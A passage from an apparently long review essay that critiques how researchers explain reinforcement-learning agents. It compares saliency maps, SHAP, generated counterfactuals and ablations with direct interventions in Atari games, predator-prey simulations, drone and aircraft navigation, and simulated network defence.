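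The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers excluded participants who never looked at the counterfactuals. Each group began with 30 people. The rule reduced the group with the new counterfactuals to 23, but it couldn't remove anyone from the group that saw no counterfactuals. The researchers also based the correct answers on the agents' rewards. They counted "ghosts" as correct for the agent rewarded for staying alive. That agent survived about nine times as long as the others, but nobody had tested whether it used the ghosts' positions.

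### When the generator changes too much

Huber and colleagues introduce their method with an agent that doesn't take the shortest route to a pill. In the counterfactual frame, a ghost is gone and the agent takes that route, which they say indicates that it was "afraid of the ghost". If the agent changes its action on that frame, and nothing else in the frame has changed, the ghost's presence mattered. But it is hard to guarantee that nothing else has changed. In Olson and colleagues' frames, small objects such as shots sometimes vanish, and one Seaquest frame contains two submarines although the player only ever has one. Participants in the later study also complained about artefacts.

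Better generators would remove the strange objects but might make it even harder to tell which feature caused the action. Suppose a generator were trained to translate "flee" frames into "stay" frames for the toy prey. No "stay" frame from training contains a predator or a fleeing neighbour, so a generator that learned to draw realistic "stay" frames would remove both, whichever signal the prey used. The edited frame would look realistic and flip the action, but it would not show which of the two signals mattered.

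Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, measured such side effects in an agent that moves rental bikes between five stations. The agent's observation has 38 features, including the number of bikes at each station and the weather. They compared a version of the GANterfactual method with three methods that search through states the simulator can reach. The GANterfactual generator's counterfactuals changed about 69% of the features on average, and 18% of the counterfactuals were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. The searches produced only possible counterfactuals, and the search that changed the fewest features changed 31% of them. That search took over three minutes per explanation, while the trained generator took less than a millisecond.

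Even changing 31% of 38 features alters about a dozen of them at once. A reachable state follows the rules of the world, but it can't be used to isolate the effect of a feature that always changes together with others.

### Editing the world instead of the picture

A researcher who suspects that a ghost determines the agent's route can remove the ghost from the game and let the agent keep playing. Only painting over its pixels would leave an invisible ghost that could still kill the player. Atrey and colleagues sort interventions into three classes by what they change. The "concept" in the table is the subject of the claim being tested, such as an enemy being close.

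| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Stays the same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes unintentionally | Moving the player to a new position |

Most saliency methods use distortions. Which of the other two classes an edit belongs to depends on the claim being tested. For example, moving an enemy to the far side of a wall keeps it three squares away from the player but stops it from reaching them. This edit is suitable for testing a claim about distance, but "fat-handed" for testing a claim about danger.

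A semantics-preserving edit is useful for testing a claim that predicts the agent will behave the same way after the edit. For example, if an agent aims at gaps in a wall, it should aim at a gap wherever the gap appears. Testing a claim that some feature causes an action also requires an edit that deliberately changes that feature and as little else as possible. The three classes have no name for this kind of edit.

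Ordinary Atari software wasn't built for such edits. For *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that researchers can pause a game, change its state and resume it. HackAtari instead edits the memory of the original games. It offered more than 224 variations of over 33 games when Blüml and colleagues described it.

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) test two agents that walk to the end of a T-shaped maze to collect a pill on the left or the right. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type (grass or sand) always matched the pill's side, while Agent B trained on all four combinations. Both agents find the pill about 99% of the time when floor and pill match, so watching them there can't reveal a difference. The researchers then set the pill's side independently of the floor,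 and the floor independently of the pill, and estimated the results from 1,000 runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the pill when the experimenter sets its side | 54% and 47% | 99.6% and 99.6% |
| Goes to the side matching the floor when the experimenter sets the floor | 99.6% and 98.7% | 52% and 50% |

Each cell gives two figures, one for each side or one for each type of floor. Agent A follows the floor and finds the pill only by chance, while agent B follows the pill. The experiment measured directly where each agent went, so it needed no map or score.

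### Forty-six claims about saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues found that researchers rarely ran such tests. The 46 claims they collected came from 11 papers, out of 90 that cited saliency methods. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted regions to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also used the map to explain the agent's behaviour. One claim was that an agent crossing a road in Freeway "correctly ignores" distant cars in favour of more dangerous ones nearby. Another was that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it has almost reached its target.

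In one of the three cases with further experimental evidence, the researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right beside it. This simple test could have proved them wrong, but the agent went past without eating the pellet.

Atrey and colleagues recommend making claims testable by stating them in three parts: what is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results from it. They wrote three hypotheses in this form and tested them in Toybox with three kinds of saliency map.

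### Tunnels in Breakout

Breakout agents often clear a column of bricks, making a tunnel that lets the ball bounce above the wall and destroy many more. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, and researchers had taken this as evidence that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if agents do learn this, a tunnel should be salient wherever it is.

The experimenters moved the bricks sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, which might explain the difference, they also moved the paddle and ball to the left, but the original saliency pattern still didn't return. The tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its position, so it can't be evidence that the agent has a general ability to recognise tunnels. The experiment recorded the saliency maps but not where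 the ball went, so it doesn't rule out that the agent aimed at tunnels in some places.

Tosch and colleagues did measure where the ball went, using a different Breakout agent. For each brick in turn, they removed all the others in its column, so that hitting it would complete a tunnel, and counted the steps until the agent did so. An agent that aimed at tunnels should finish them quickly in any column, or at least show a similar pattern on both sides. This agent cleared one central column very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left a little more slowly. The rest took longer, all about the same time. The agent sent the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like, which is much better evidence against deliberate tunnelling, at least for this agent.

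### The score display in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game, similar to Pac-Man, in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues hypothesised that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, and altered the display in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
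- changing it to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four changed the rewards the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the display over time was almost the same as in the unaltered game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was weak, from 0.04 to 0.27 for the object-based maps. The paper's text reports that only one of these four correlations was statistically significant, but its table shows three. Some of the correlation may also be an artefact, because the researchers set saliency to zero once an agent had died.

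They conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, since similar maps went with quite different results. That is right, but the experiment also supports part of the hypothesis. Altering the score display harmed the agent's play, so the display the map highlighted probably did matter. The map couldn't show what the agent used the display for, or which alterations would do the most damage. A score that counts down from 3,000 is also unlike anything in training, so the unfamiliar input may explain some of the deaths.

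### Enemies in Amidar

The third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so to avoid them, because enemies seemed to be more salient when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames from one episode and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured the saliency again. If near enemies are more salient, the correlations between saliency and distance should be negative.

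| Enemy | Correlation in normal play | Correlation when the experimenters moved the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
| 2 | about −0.03 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 |

These figures come from the object-based maps. In normal play, the correlation was statistically significant for enemies 3 and 4, but in opposite directions. (The paper prints −0.298 for the second enemy, but the reported p-value of 0.35 fits −0.03.) Successive frames of one episode are very similar, so 1,000 of them contain much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones. When the experimenters moved the enemies, all five correlations were close to zero and none was significant.

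The blur maps gave the original impression more support. In normal play, nearer enemies were more salient in all five cases, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, only the first case still showed a significant effect, with a correlation of −0.13. Distance by itself seems to explain little of why nearer enemies were more salient in normal play.

This refutes that reading of the saliency map, since an enemy being bright on the map doesn't mean that the agent is responding to how close it is. It doesn't show that the agent ignores enemies, because nobody measured whether the agent moved differently when an enemy came closer. An agent that responds to enemies at any distance could avoid them well even if their saliency were equally high at every distance.

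The agent might also survive without watching the enemies. Tosch and colleagues observed that enemies in the original Amidar seem to follow fixed loops. An agent could learn to avoid them by always taking the same route at the same speed, using the score display to track how far along the route it was. This is a guess, but it would fit the early deaths when the score was changed.

### From a claim to a test

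Testing whether the agent avoids enemies requires a claim about its moves, such as "At a junction, this agent is less likely to enter a corridor if an enemy is three squares along it than if the corridor is empty." The claim would be false if the agent entered the corridor equally often in both cases.

The researcher then pauses the game when the player is at a junction, makes several copies that differ only in the enemy's position (in the left corridor, in the right corridor, far away, or absent), and records the probability of each move in each copy. Repeating this at many junctions guards against the dependence on location seen in Breakout, and trying many enemy positions produces a map of the agent's responses. If the probabilities change with the enemy's position, the agent responds to the enemy, even if a saliency map barely highlights the enemy. If they don't, the agent must be surviving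 in some other way.

Letting the copies play on shows whether the agent actually escapes, but Tosch and colleagues warn that if the game reads an enemy's looping path from a table, a moved enemy will jump back to its place in the loop on the next step. They therefore made the enemies turn at random or chase the player when they see it, and compared the agents' scores. The score also depends on how much of the maze the agent covers, so counting collisions would measure avoidance more directly.

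The edit must also leave the agent a way to succeed. When Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at different angles, the agent scored nothing if the ball started out exactly horizontal. The game has no gravity, so the ball bounced from side to side forever and no player could have reached it. If an edit puts an enemy in the only exit and the agent dies, its death isn't evidence that it failed to notice the enemy.

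Atrey and colleagues point out that repeated edits don't work well on agents with a memory, since the agent may still be reacting to an earlier edit. Déletang and colleagues' simulator avoids this problem by recording the agent's memory along with the state of the world, so that every test can start from the same moment with the same random seed.

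## What fleeing and avoiding agents respond to

In the Amidar tests, the researchers moved enemies and recorded how salient the enemies were, but not where the player went. Mi and colleagues recorded the movements of simulated prey and attributed their turns to features of the observation. They then altered the training, the actions and the observations and watched how the prey behaved. They conclude that a prey steers mainly by the position of the nearest predator, and that it is trying to reach the boundary between the areas closest to different predators. The evidence that the nearest predator matters is fairly good, but the evidence that the prey aim for a boundary is much weaker.

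### Prey that learned to herd

Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, built the environment that Mi and colleagues later adapted. They trained 3 predators and 10 prey together in a square world 2 metres wide. A prey loses 1 point for being caught. At each step, it also loses 0.1 times its turn rate and 0.01 times its acceleration. Under the limits they set, these penalties are at most 0.05 points for turning and 0.01 for accelerating. Nothing in the reward encourages the prey to stay together.

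The prey came to align their headings with their neighbours' during training. Li and colleagues measured alignment by comparing each prey's heading with its nearest neighbour's, on a scale where parallel headings score 1 and random headings average 0.64. The average score rose from 0.65 to 0.82 during training, and to about 0.96 once a flock had formed.

Prey that flee the same predator in the same direction look aligned even if they ignore each other. To rule this out, Li and colleagues removed the predators after training, and the prey still aligned. Prey that had trained without predators never aligned. This suggests that the prey learned to respond to each other because of the predators.

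The prey in this experiment, however, could see the whole world, so their observations had always included all three predators. Removing the predators replaced those entries with zeros, an input unlike anything in training and as ambiguous as the (0, 0) that Mi and colleagues used in their walled world.

### What makes a prey turn

Mi and colleagues ran SHAP on observations from 50 prey over 500 time steps, with 100 random observations as the background. The relative position of the nearest predator had the strongest effect on turning. Even the top-ranked feature for acceleration, a predator's position, had a negligible score.

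The ranking for turning partly depends on observations that could never occur. Each prey receives a list of predators, nearest first. When SHAP replaces the nearest predator's position with one from another moment, that predator may end up further away than the next one on the list.

The east-west and north-south parts of a position also got different scores, although the open world is the same in every direction. Mi and colleagues attribute this to uneven data and to the way SHAP scores depend on context. The policy could also treat directions differently, since nothing in training forces it to treat them alike. Rotating every recorded scene by 90° and running SHAP again would help identify the cause. The data would be responsible if the scores swapped, and the policy would be responsible if they stayed the same.

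Acceleration can be important even though its scores are low. If a prey accelerates as hard as it can nearly all the time, its acceleration hardly varies, so SHAP has little to divide among the features. The rewards favour this behaviour, because the total penalty for 100 steps of full acceleration is only as large as the penalty for one capture.

Mi and colleagues also fixed the trained prey's acceleration at its maximum, and the prey still formed compact groups. This tested the original policy directly and showed that the prey don't need to vary their acceleration to herd. The result is less surprising if they normally vary it very little.

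### Does retraining confirm the attribution?

Mi and colleagues retrained agents using 20 random seeds and present the results as proof that the SHAP results reflect causes and not just correlations. Agents still herded when retrained without their neighbours' orientations, but not without relative positions.

These experiments involve new policies and also measure a different outcome. SHAP scored the influences on one prey's turn at one moment, whereas herding involves many prey over hundreds of steps, so a feature that barely affects any single turn can still have a large effect on herding. For example, a constant pull that turns a prey towards its neighbours at 0.01 radians per second is only 2% of the maximum turn rate, but over 500 steps of 0.1 seconds it turns the prey by 29°.

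It is also unclear which positions Mi and colleagues removed. If they removed only the neighbours' positions, the result shows that herding requires those positions but doesn't test the predator feature that SHAP ranked first. If they also removed the predators' positions, the prey couldn't locate any other agent, so their failure to coordinate is unsurprising.

A simple test of the original prey would be to take a recorded observation, move the nearest predator from the prey's left to the matching position on its right, and run the policy again. A prey that turns away from the nearest predator should now turn the other way. Moving a neighbour in the same way would show how much it matters compared with the predator.

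Watching prey cannot replace editing their observations, even when their behaviour follows a clear pattern. In *Self-organization of collective escape in pigeon flocks*, simulated pigeons turn away from a predator's heading with a force that does not depend on the predator's distance, yet they escape more often when it is closer, as real pigeons do. An observer would naturally but wrongly conclude that the simulated birds' rule for avoiding the predator used distance.

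### A map of responses

To see how the prey's response varies from place to place, Mi and colleagues introduce what they call an Agent Response Map. They make one as follows:

1. Take one moment of the simulation, with every animal in its place.
2. Put a virtual prey at some location. The other animals cannot see it, so it doesn't affect them.
3. Work out what the virtual prey would observe there.
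4. Run the trained policy on this observation and record the turn rate.
5. Repeat this across the whole world and colour each location by its turn rate.

Unlike SHAP, this method never mixes features from different moments. However, moving the virtual prey changes its distance and direction from every other animal at once, so the map shows where the response changes but not which feature is responsible.

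The turn rate changed abruptly along the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the world into one region per predator, each containing the points closer to that predator than to any other. The gradient of the turn rate with respect to location was about 40 near these boundaries and below 5 elsewhere. (The contrast is more meaningful than the figure of 40. If the turn rate really jumps, the measured gradient depends on the spacing of the locations. A jump of 1 between points 0.025 apart gives 40, and halving the spacing would give 80.)

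Mi and colleagues explain that prey on opposite sides of a boundary must turn in opposite directions to escape. Suppose the virtual prey faces north between two predators, one to its west and one to its east. Just west of the midpoint between them, the nearer predator is on the prey's left, so the prey turns right. Just east of the midpoint, the nearer predator is on its right, so it turns left. If the prey faced south, both turns would be reversed. The map therefore depends on the virtual prey's heading, which the paper doesn't specify.

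The jump may also come partly from the format of the observation. The list starts with the nearest predator, so crossing the boundary swaps the first two entries. In the example, the first entry changes from a predator a metre to the west to one a metre to the east, although the prey has hardly moved. Even a policy that responds smoothly to the first entry would change its output abruptly. To check this, an experimenter could keep the virtual prey still near the boundary and swap the two entries. If the turn reversed, the policy would be responding to the order of the list.

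The map offers some support for the SHAP ranking. With three or more predators, the second and third entries also swap in some places, and the input jumps there too. If the gradient stays below 5 in those places, the policy probably makes little use of the predators further down the list.

### Is the boundary a goal?

Mi and colleagues call the boundary the prey's "desired convergence target". While the predators were still, the prey settled about 0.05 from the boundary. The prey strayed from it when the predators hunted between steps 100 and 150, and returned within 30 seconds of the hunt's end. When the predators could move twice as fast as the prey, the prey strayed further and took longer to return. In another test, the researchers gave the prey a sudden push, and the prey stayed within 0.15 of the boundary and soon returned. Prey following three standard flocking models strayed further.

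This is good evidence that the prey end up near the boundary, but weak evidence that they are trying to reach it, because simply avoiding predators can have the same effect. Suppose each predator in the example repels the prey with a strength of 1/d², where d is its distance in metres. A prey 0.2 metres east of the midpoint is 0.8 metres from the eastern predator, which pushes it west with a strength of 1.56, and 1.2 metres from the western one, which pushes it east with a strength of 0.69. The net push is 0.87 to the west, back towards the boundary, even though the boundary is not part of the rule.

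Programmers have written evaders with and without a geometric objective. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021) uses one whose rule only pushes it away from its pursuers, and as a result it heads for the middle of the widest gap between two of them when it can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems* (2018) uses one that is explicitly programmed to enlarge a Voronoi region. We know that evader's objective is geometric from its program, not from its path.

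The open world also wraps around, so a prey that leaves on one side reappears on the other. Running from one predator therefore soon brings the prey closer to another, and a prey that keeps running from the nearest predator will often be near a boundary.

A better comparison than the flocking models would be prey that simply turn away from the nearest predator. If they settled as close to the boundary as the trained prey of Mi and colleagues, there would be no reason to credit those trained prey with a goal. In the simulations of *Aquarium* (2024), prey that followed a turn-away rule earned considerably more reward than trained prey, which did only slightly better than prey that moved at random. The trained prey in *Aquarium* showed only a slight tendency to move away from the predator, so training an agent as prey doesn't guarantee that it learns to flee.

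The experimenter could also leave the nearest predator where it is and move the other one a metre further away, which shifts the midpoint between them by half a metre. A prey that flees only the nearest predator should turn exactly as before, while one that steers for the boundary should adjust its turn. The nearest predator dominated the SHAP scores, which favours simple flight, because a boundary depends equally on the predators on both sides of it.

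### Circling inside the walls

The prey in the walled world kept circling even with the predator's position fixed at (0, 0), and Mi and colleagues interpret this as a strategy for avoiding the walls. As evidence, they show that the value estimate falls near the walls and that a prey's actual location had a higher estimated value than the nearest point on a wall.

This shows that the value network has learned that walls are bad, but a different network chooses the actions.

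The prey might circle without tracking the walls. With the limits in Li and colleagues' simulation, a prey moving at 0.5 metres per second and turning at the maximum rate of 0.5 radians per second follows a circle with a radius of 1 metre, which just fits inside a world 2 metres wide. Contact with the walls could push a prey towards the middle until its circle fitted. Mi and colleagues may have used different limits, but a constant turn is worth ruling out.

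The observation doesn't describe the walls directly, so a prey can locate them only from its own coordinates. A good test of whether it uses those coordinates to avoid the walls would be to hold them constant in the input and see whether the prey starts hitting the walls or circles as before.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence about where the circling came from. Prey trained without a penalty for touching the walls gathered at the edges, while prey trained with the penalty circled. The penalty seems to be why the prey learned to circle, though the comparison doesn't show which features keep them circling.

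### Aircraft and a no-fly zone

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025), an aircraft has to avoid a fixed no-fly zone instead of a pursuer. The zone is a circle in the middle of a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles, which the aircraft crosses. The agent receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. At each step the aircraft turns 5° left, turns 5° right or flies straight. The agent loses 200 points if the aircraft enters the zone.

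Mehmeti and colleagues calculated the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each input during a sample flight. The zone's coordinates had the largest gradients between steps 150 and 200, when the aircraft passed close to the zone. After that, the distance to the target had the largest gradient. They conclude that the agent shifted its priority from safety to reaching the target.

However, the zone's centre was always at (20, 20). The agent could learn to avoid the middle of the square from the aircraft's own coordinates, and it had no chance in training to learn how to respond to a zone in a different place. Two standard methods therefore rank the zone's coordinates differently. The gradient ranks them first because it measures how the Q-value would change if they changed, even though they never did. SHAP with a background from training would rank them last, because it gives zero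 to any feature that never varied.

The gradients also measure how the value of the best action changes, so they could be large even if the zone had no effect on which way the aircraft turned. The ranking also depends on the units. If the heading were in radians instead of degrees, its gradient would be 57 times as large, although the aircraft would fly the same route.

Mehmeti and colleagues based their interpretation on the saliency maps and didn't test it by moving the zone. An experimenter could shift the zone 10 miles to one side, both in the simulator and in the agent's input. An agent that uses the coordinates should fly around the zone's new position, whereas one that has memorised the map would still avoid the old position in the middle and might fly into the zone.

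### Drones and obstacles

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Aouf and Song, 2020) describes a drone trained to fly to a goal around randomly placed stones. The drone received a depth image, which shows how far away things are, and six numbers describing its motion and the goal's location. It reached the goal in about 75% of test flights.

He et al. calculated SHAP values relative to a reference observation that combined a depth image with no obstacles and the state of a drone that had just taken off. This is a sensible comparison for studying avoidance because it helps explain why the drone acted differently than it would have with a clear view. At one step, when the drone turned right near a stone, SHAP attributed the turn to image features that corresponded to the stone's edges. Over 20 flights and 2,858 steps, however, the angle to the goal was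 the most important feature for steering.

These results are compatible if the drone had a clear path most of the time. To find out what matters for avoidance, it would be better to average only over the steps when an obstacle was within 5 metres, the distance at which the reward function began to penalise the drone for being too close.

The reference also affects the written explanations that He and colleagues generate. One of them describes the drone's action as "slow down" when it has only just taken off. The phrase means that the drone chose a lower speed than the 3.71 metres per second it would choose for the reference observation.

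He et al. didn't test the explanations by editing the image or moving a stone. They acknowledge that some explanations make no sense, and say the policy needs more training. But a strange explanation may accurately describe a flawed policy.

Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used SHAP on another drone. Its turns depended mainly on the depth image and the direction of the goal, and hardly at all on the distance to the goal. When an obstacle forced the drone off course, the SHAP scores showed the goal's direction contributing towards turning back and the image contributing against it, which kept the drone clear of the obstacle. The scores for forward speed barely varied, because the drone nearly always flew at full speed. Mi and colleagues' low scores for acceleration may have the same cause.

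Hickling and colleagues checked that the SHAP values added up to the drone's actual turn rate, apart from a constant difference. That checks the calculation but not the rule for missing features, since Shapley values add up under any rule. The team also disturbed the depth images to test a system for detecting attacks, and this changed how the drone steered. The policy therefore depends on the image, but the disturbance was noise designed to mislead the network, so the change in steering doesn't show that the drone responds to the edges of obstacles.

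A drone's policy can also be designed to show its priorities. *Interpretable group gated priority traces for scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy for flying a drone through a simulated city. The policy sorts its 16 inputs into seven groups, such as wind and obstacle distance, and learns a weight for each group at every step. The weights for wind and obstacle distance matched changes in those conditions more closely than they matched the absolute levels, by 39% and 19% respectively. This correlation doesn't establish that the weights determine how the drone flies. All 16 inputs also reach the later layers by a route that bypasses the weights, so the policy could respond to the wind even when its weight is close to zero.

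### Changing the pursuers

In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach to most of the drone studies by intervening without attributing the evader's actions to particular features. They trained an evader against three pursuers, then kept its policy fixed and replaced the pursuers with scripted ones. "Chasers" headed straight for the evader, while "Interceptors" headed for the closest point where they could cut it off.

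Over 1,000 episodes, the trained pursuers hit the evader 99,700 times, compared with 1,377 times for three Interceptors and 144 for three Chasers. The evader circled at one of two distinct distances from the centre against the scripted teams, but its circling was much more spread out against the trained pursuers.

The evader used the same policy throughout, so it must have been responding, directly or indirectly, to what the pursuers did. But the teams of pursuers differed in where they went, how they approached and how often they collided with the evader, so the experiment can't show which of these differences changed its path. One way to find out would be to move one pursuer at a time in the evader's input, at matching moments from the different games.

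## What agents facing an opponent respond to

Sharma and colleagues changed an evader's opponents but left its observations unchanged. Two other studies removed part of what an agent could observe about its opponent. In one, the agents defend a computer network against an intruder, and in the other, simulated humanoids try to run past a blocker.

### Defending a computer network

In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained defenders in CybORG, a simulator of a manufacturing plant's network. The network has 13 machines in three zones: user machines, enterprise servers, and an operational zone whose main server keeps the plant running. The attacker starts with a permanent foothold on one user machine and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server. The defender can analyse a machine, stop malicious processes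 on it, restore it to a clean state, or set up a decoy service to lure the attacker. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 or 1 points for every machine the attacker controls, depending on the machine. It also loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the operational server and 1 point each time it restores a machine, so the best possible score is 0.

The basic observation is 52 bits, four for each machine. Two of the four bits describe activity on the machine (none, a scan or an exploit), and the other two describe the attacker's access to it (none, user or administrator).

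Of the two scripted attackers, B-line knows the network's layout and heads almost straight for the operational server, while Meander has to explore the network zone by zone. Foley and colleagues trained two defenders against B-line. The first, AK ("Action Knowledge"), receives the 52 bits plus one showing whether its last action succeeded. The second, SR ("State Representation"), receives similar information as 27 numbers, two for each machine and one for the last action. A third defender, trained against Meander, receives only the 52 bits.

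The researchers then removed the information about access, scans and the last action, one group at a time. The table gives the mean scores they report, with the intact defenders' scores over 100 steps for comparison.

| Defender | Intact | Without access | Without scans | Without last action's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AK | −14.43 | large fall | smaller fall | −30.42 |
| SR | −12.95 | large fall | larger fall | −40.6 |
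| Meander defender | −17.71 | −781.23 | −44.70 | never had this bit |

We can judge how bad −781.23 is by comparing it with the score of a defender that doesn't respond to the attacker at all. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) reproduces scores, also for 100 steps, for some simple defenders from the organisers of the CAGE Challenge, a competition that uses this network.

| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
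|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −1,134.03 | −972.43 |
| Acts at random | −726.92 | −566.41 |
| Uses only Restore, following a simple rule | −184.34 | −192.63 |

Without access information, the Meander defender lost four fifths as many points as a defender that does nothing, and more than one that acts at random. Penalties for its own restores can account for only a small part of this loss, since they total at most 100 points in 100 steps. The attacker must have caused most of the loss, so the defender had largely stopped protecting the network.

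The smaller falls are harder to interpret. The Meander defender lost 27 more points without scan information, and 27 unnecessary restores would lower its score by exactly that much. A defender that can't tell whether a restore worked might repeat it, which would lower its score even if it kept the attacker out as well as before. Outliers may also matter, since Foley and colleagues mention an AK score as low as −987.8. One such episode in 100 would lower the mean by almost 10 points, more than half of AK's fall without the last-action bit.

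In a later version of the competition, one defender's score fell while its defence stayed the same. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator discards any action sent to a defender that is still busy with its previous one, but still deducts a point if the discarded action is a Restore. The code of two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, checks whether a defender is busy before sending an action. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, KEEP lost another 99.58 points per episode and H-MARL another 145.98, yet the actions that H-MARL carried out in the network were identical at every step. Someone who looked only at the score in this ablation would conclude that the check was vital to H-MARL's defence.

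### Masked or retrained?

Foley and colleagues don't say whether they masked features in the trained defenders' input or trained new defenders without them. Their results suggest masking, at least for the last-action bit. AK and an earlier defender both trained using PPO with a bonus for exploring, and they differ mainly in that AK has this bit. The earlier defender, which never had it, scored −16.80 against B-line. If the researchers had retrained AK without the bit, it should have scored close to that, not the −30.42 they reported.

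If this is right, masking and retraining can give very different measures of the same feature. Training with the bit from the start improved the score by only about 2 points, but removing it after training worsened the score by 16. The comparison is approximate, because the two defenders may have differed in other settings.

Masking also requires a replacement value, which the paper doesn't give. If the access bits were replaced with a value meaning "no access", the masked observation falsely indicated that every machine was safe, and the defender's inaction would be a sensible response.

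*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulator updates the access bits using both detected anomalies and the defender's previous actions. The bits are therefore partly a record of what the defender has done. Removing them could hurt a defender's performance because it loses information about where the attacker is, which machines it has cleaned, or both.

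### Where SHAP and the ablation disagree

Foley and colleagues also ran SHAP on the three defenders. It ranked access first and scans second for all three, and the last action's success third for the two that observed it. They write that the ablation shows the same trend, but SR lost more without scans than without access.

One possible reason is that SHAP rankings usually depend on a feature's average effect, whereas an agent's score can depend on a few critical moments. Suppose that access has a SHAP value of 5 in every state, while scans have a value of 80 in 5 states out of 100 and 0 in the rest. The averages are 5 and 4, so access ranks first. But if the defender can still stop an attack only in those 5 states, losing the scan information will do more damage. SR's SHAP results fit this pattern, because the values for scans had the widest spread even though access ranked higher.

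It is also unclear what the SHAP scores measure. They range from roughly −100 to 100, so they can't be changes in the probability of an action. The paper describes them as effects on the reward, but the defender's total reward for a whole episode is usually between −10 and −30, so a single feature should rarely account for 100 points. SHAP may instead have explained the number of the chosen action, one of 145 in the full simulation, in which case the sizes of the scores would mean very little.

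The groups also differ in size. For AK, access takes up 26 bits and the last action's success takes up one. The groups' content overlaps too. An exploit may show up in both the activity bits and the access bits, so removing one group could leave some of its information in the other. Removing both together would test this.

The contrast between AK and SR may be the most informative result. They had the same job, similar information and scores that differed by less than 2 points, yet removing scans hurt SR much more. Part of that difference may come from the replacement value affecting bits and decimal numbers differently. If the rest of the difference is real, knowing what a task requires is not enough to tell which features a particular policy uses.

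### Are the defenders "aware"?

Foley and colleagues asked whether their agents were really defending the network or doing so as a side effect of some unintended objective. They concluded from the importance of access information that the agents "are aware that they need to remove the attackers from hosts".

The ablation doesn't show that the defenders are aware of an attacker, because a one-line program that restores any machine with its access bits set would also do badly without those bits, and it has no awareness. Nor does the ablation show that the defenders respond to an attacker on a machine by removing it from that machine. B-line's route is so predictable that, in Wolk and colleagues' tests, their best defenders did slightly better against it than a defender with perfect information about the attacker's position. A defender could therefore use the access bits to track how far the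 attack has got and set up a decoy on the next machine.

A direct test would be to change one machine's access bits in a recorded observation from "none" to "administrator" and see whether the defender becomes more likely to restore that machine. Repeating this for all 13 machines would show whether the defender follows a general rule. The user machine with the permanent foothold would be especially interesting because restoring it loses a point and achieves nothing, so a good defender should learn to ignore the attacker there.

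Another way to test the claim is to examine what the defenders do. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* for two entries to the same competition, including one from Foley's group. Most restores were on machines where the attacker had user-level access. This is stronger evidence than the ablation that the defenders direct restores at intruders. But the Remove action, which is meant to clear malicious processes, was rarely effective. The defenders may have kept using it because it carries no penalty. Inferring their intentions from the names of their actions would have meant counting many of these uses as attempts to remove an attacker.

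A defender that clearly responds to access may still protect different things depending on its reward. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained defenders on a faster version of the same network, with the same 52-bit observation and the B-line attacker. Some received the standard reward, while others earned a point for each step in which no machine was compromised and the attacker was still in the user zone.

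| Average per episode | Standard reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains high-level access in the enterprise zone | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Attacker gains high-level access in the operational zone | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Defenders trained with the standard reward almost always prevented the disruption but repeatedly let the attacker gain control of important machines. Those trained with the simple reward mostly kept the attacker out of the zones containing these machines, though they allowed slightly more disruptions. Both kinds would probably do badly without access information, so the ablation could not distinguish them. The statement "They need to remove the attackers from hosts" describes defenders trained with the simple reward much better than those trained with the standard one.

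### Newer explanations of cyber agents

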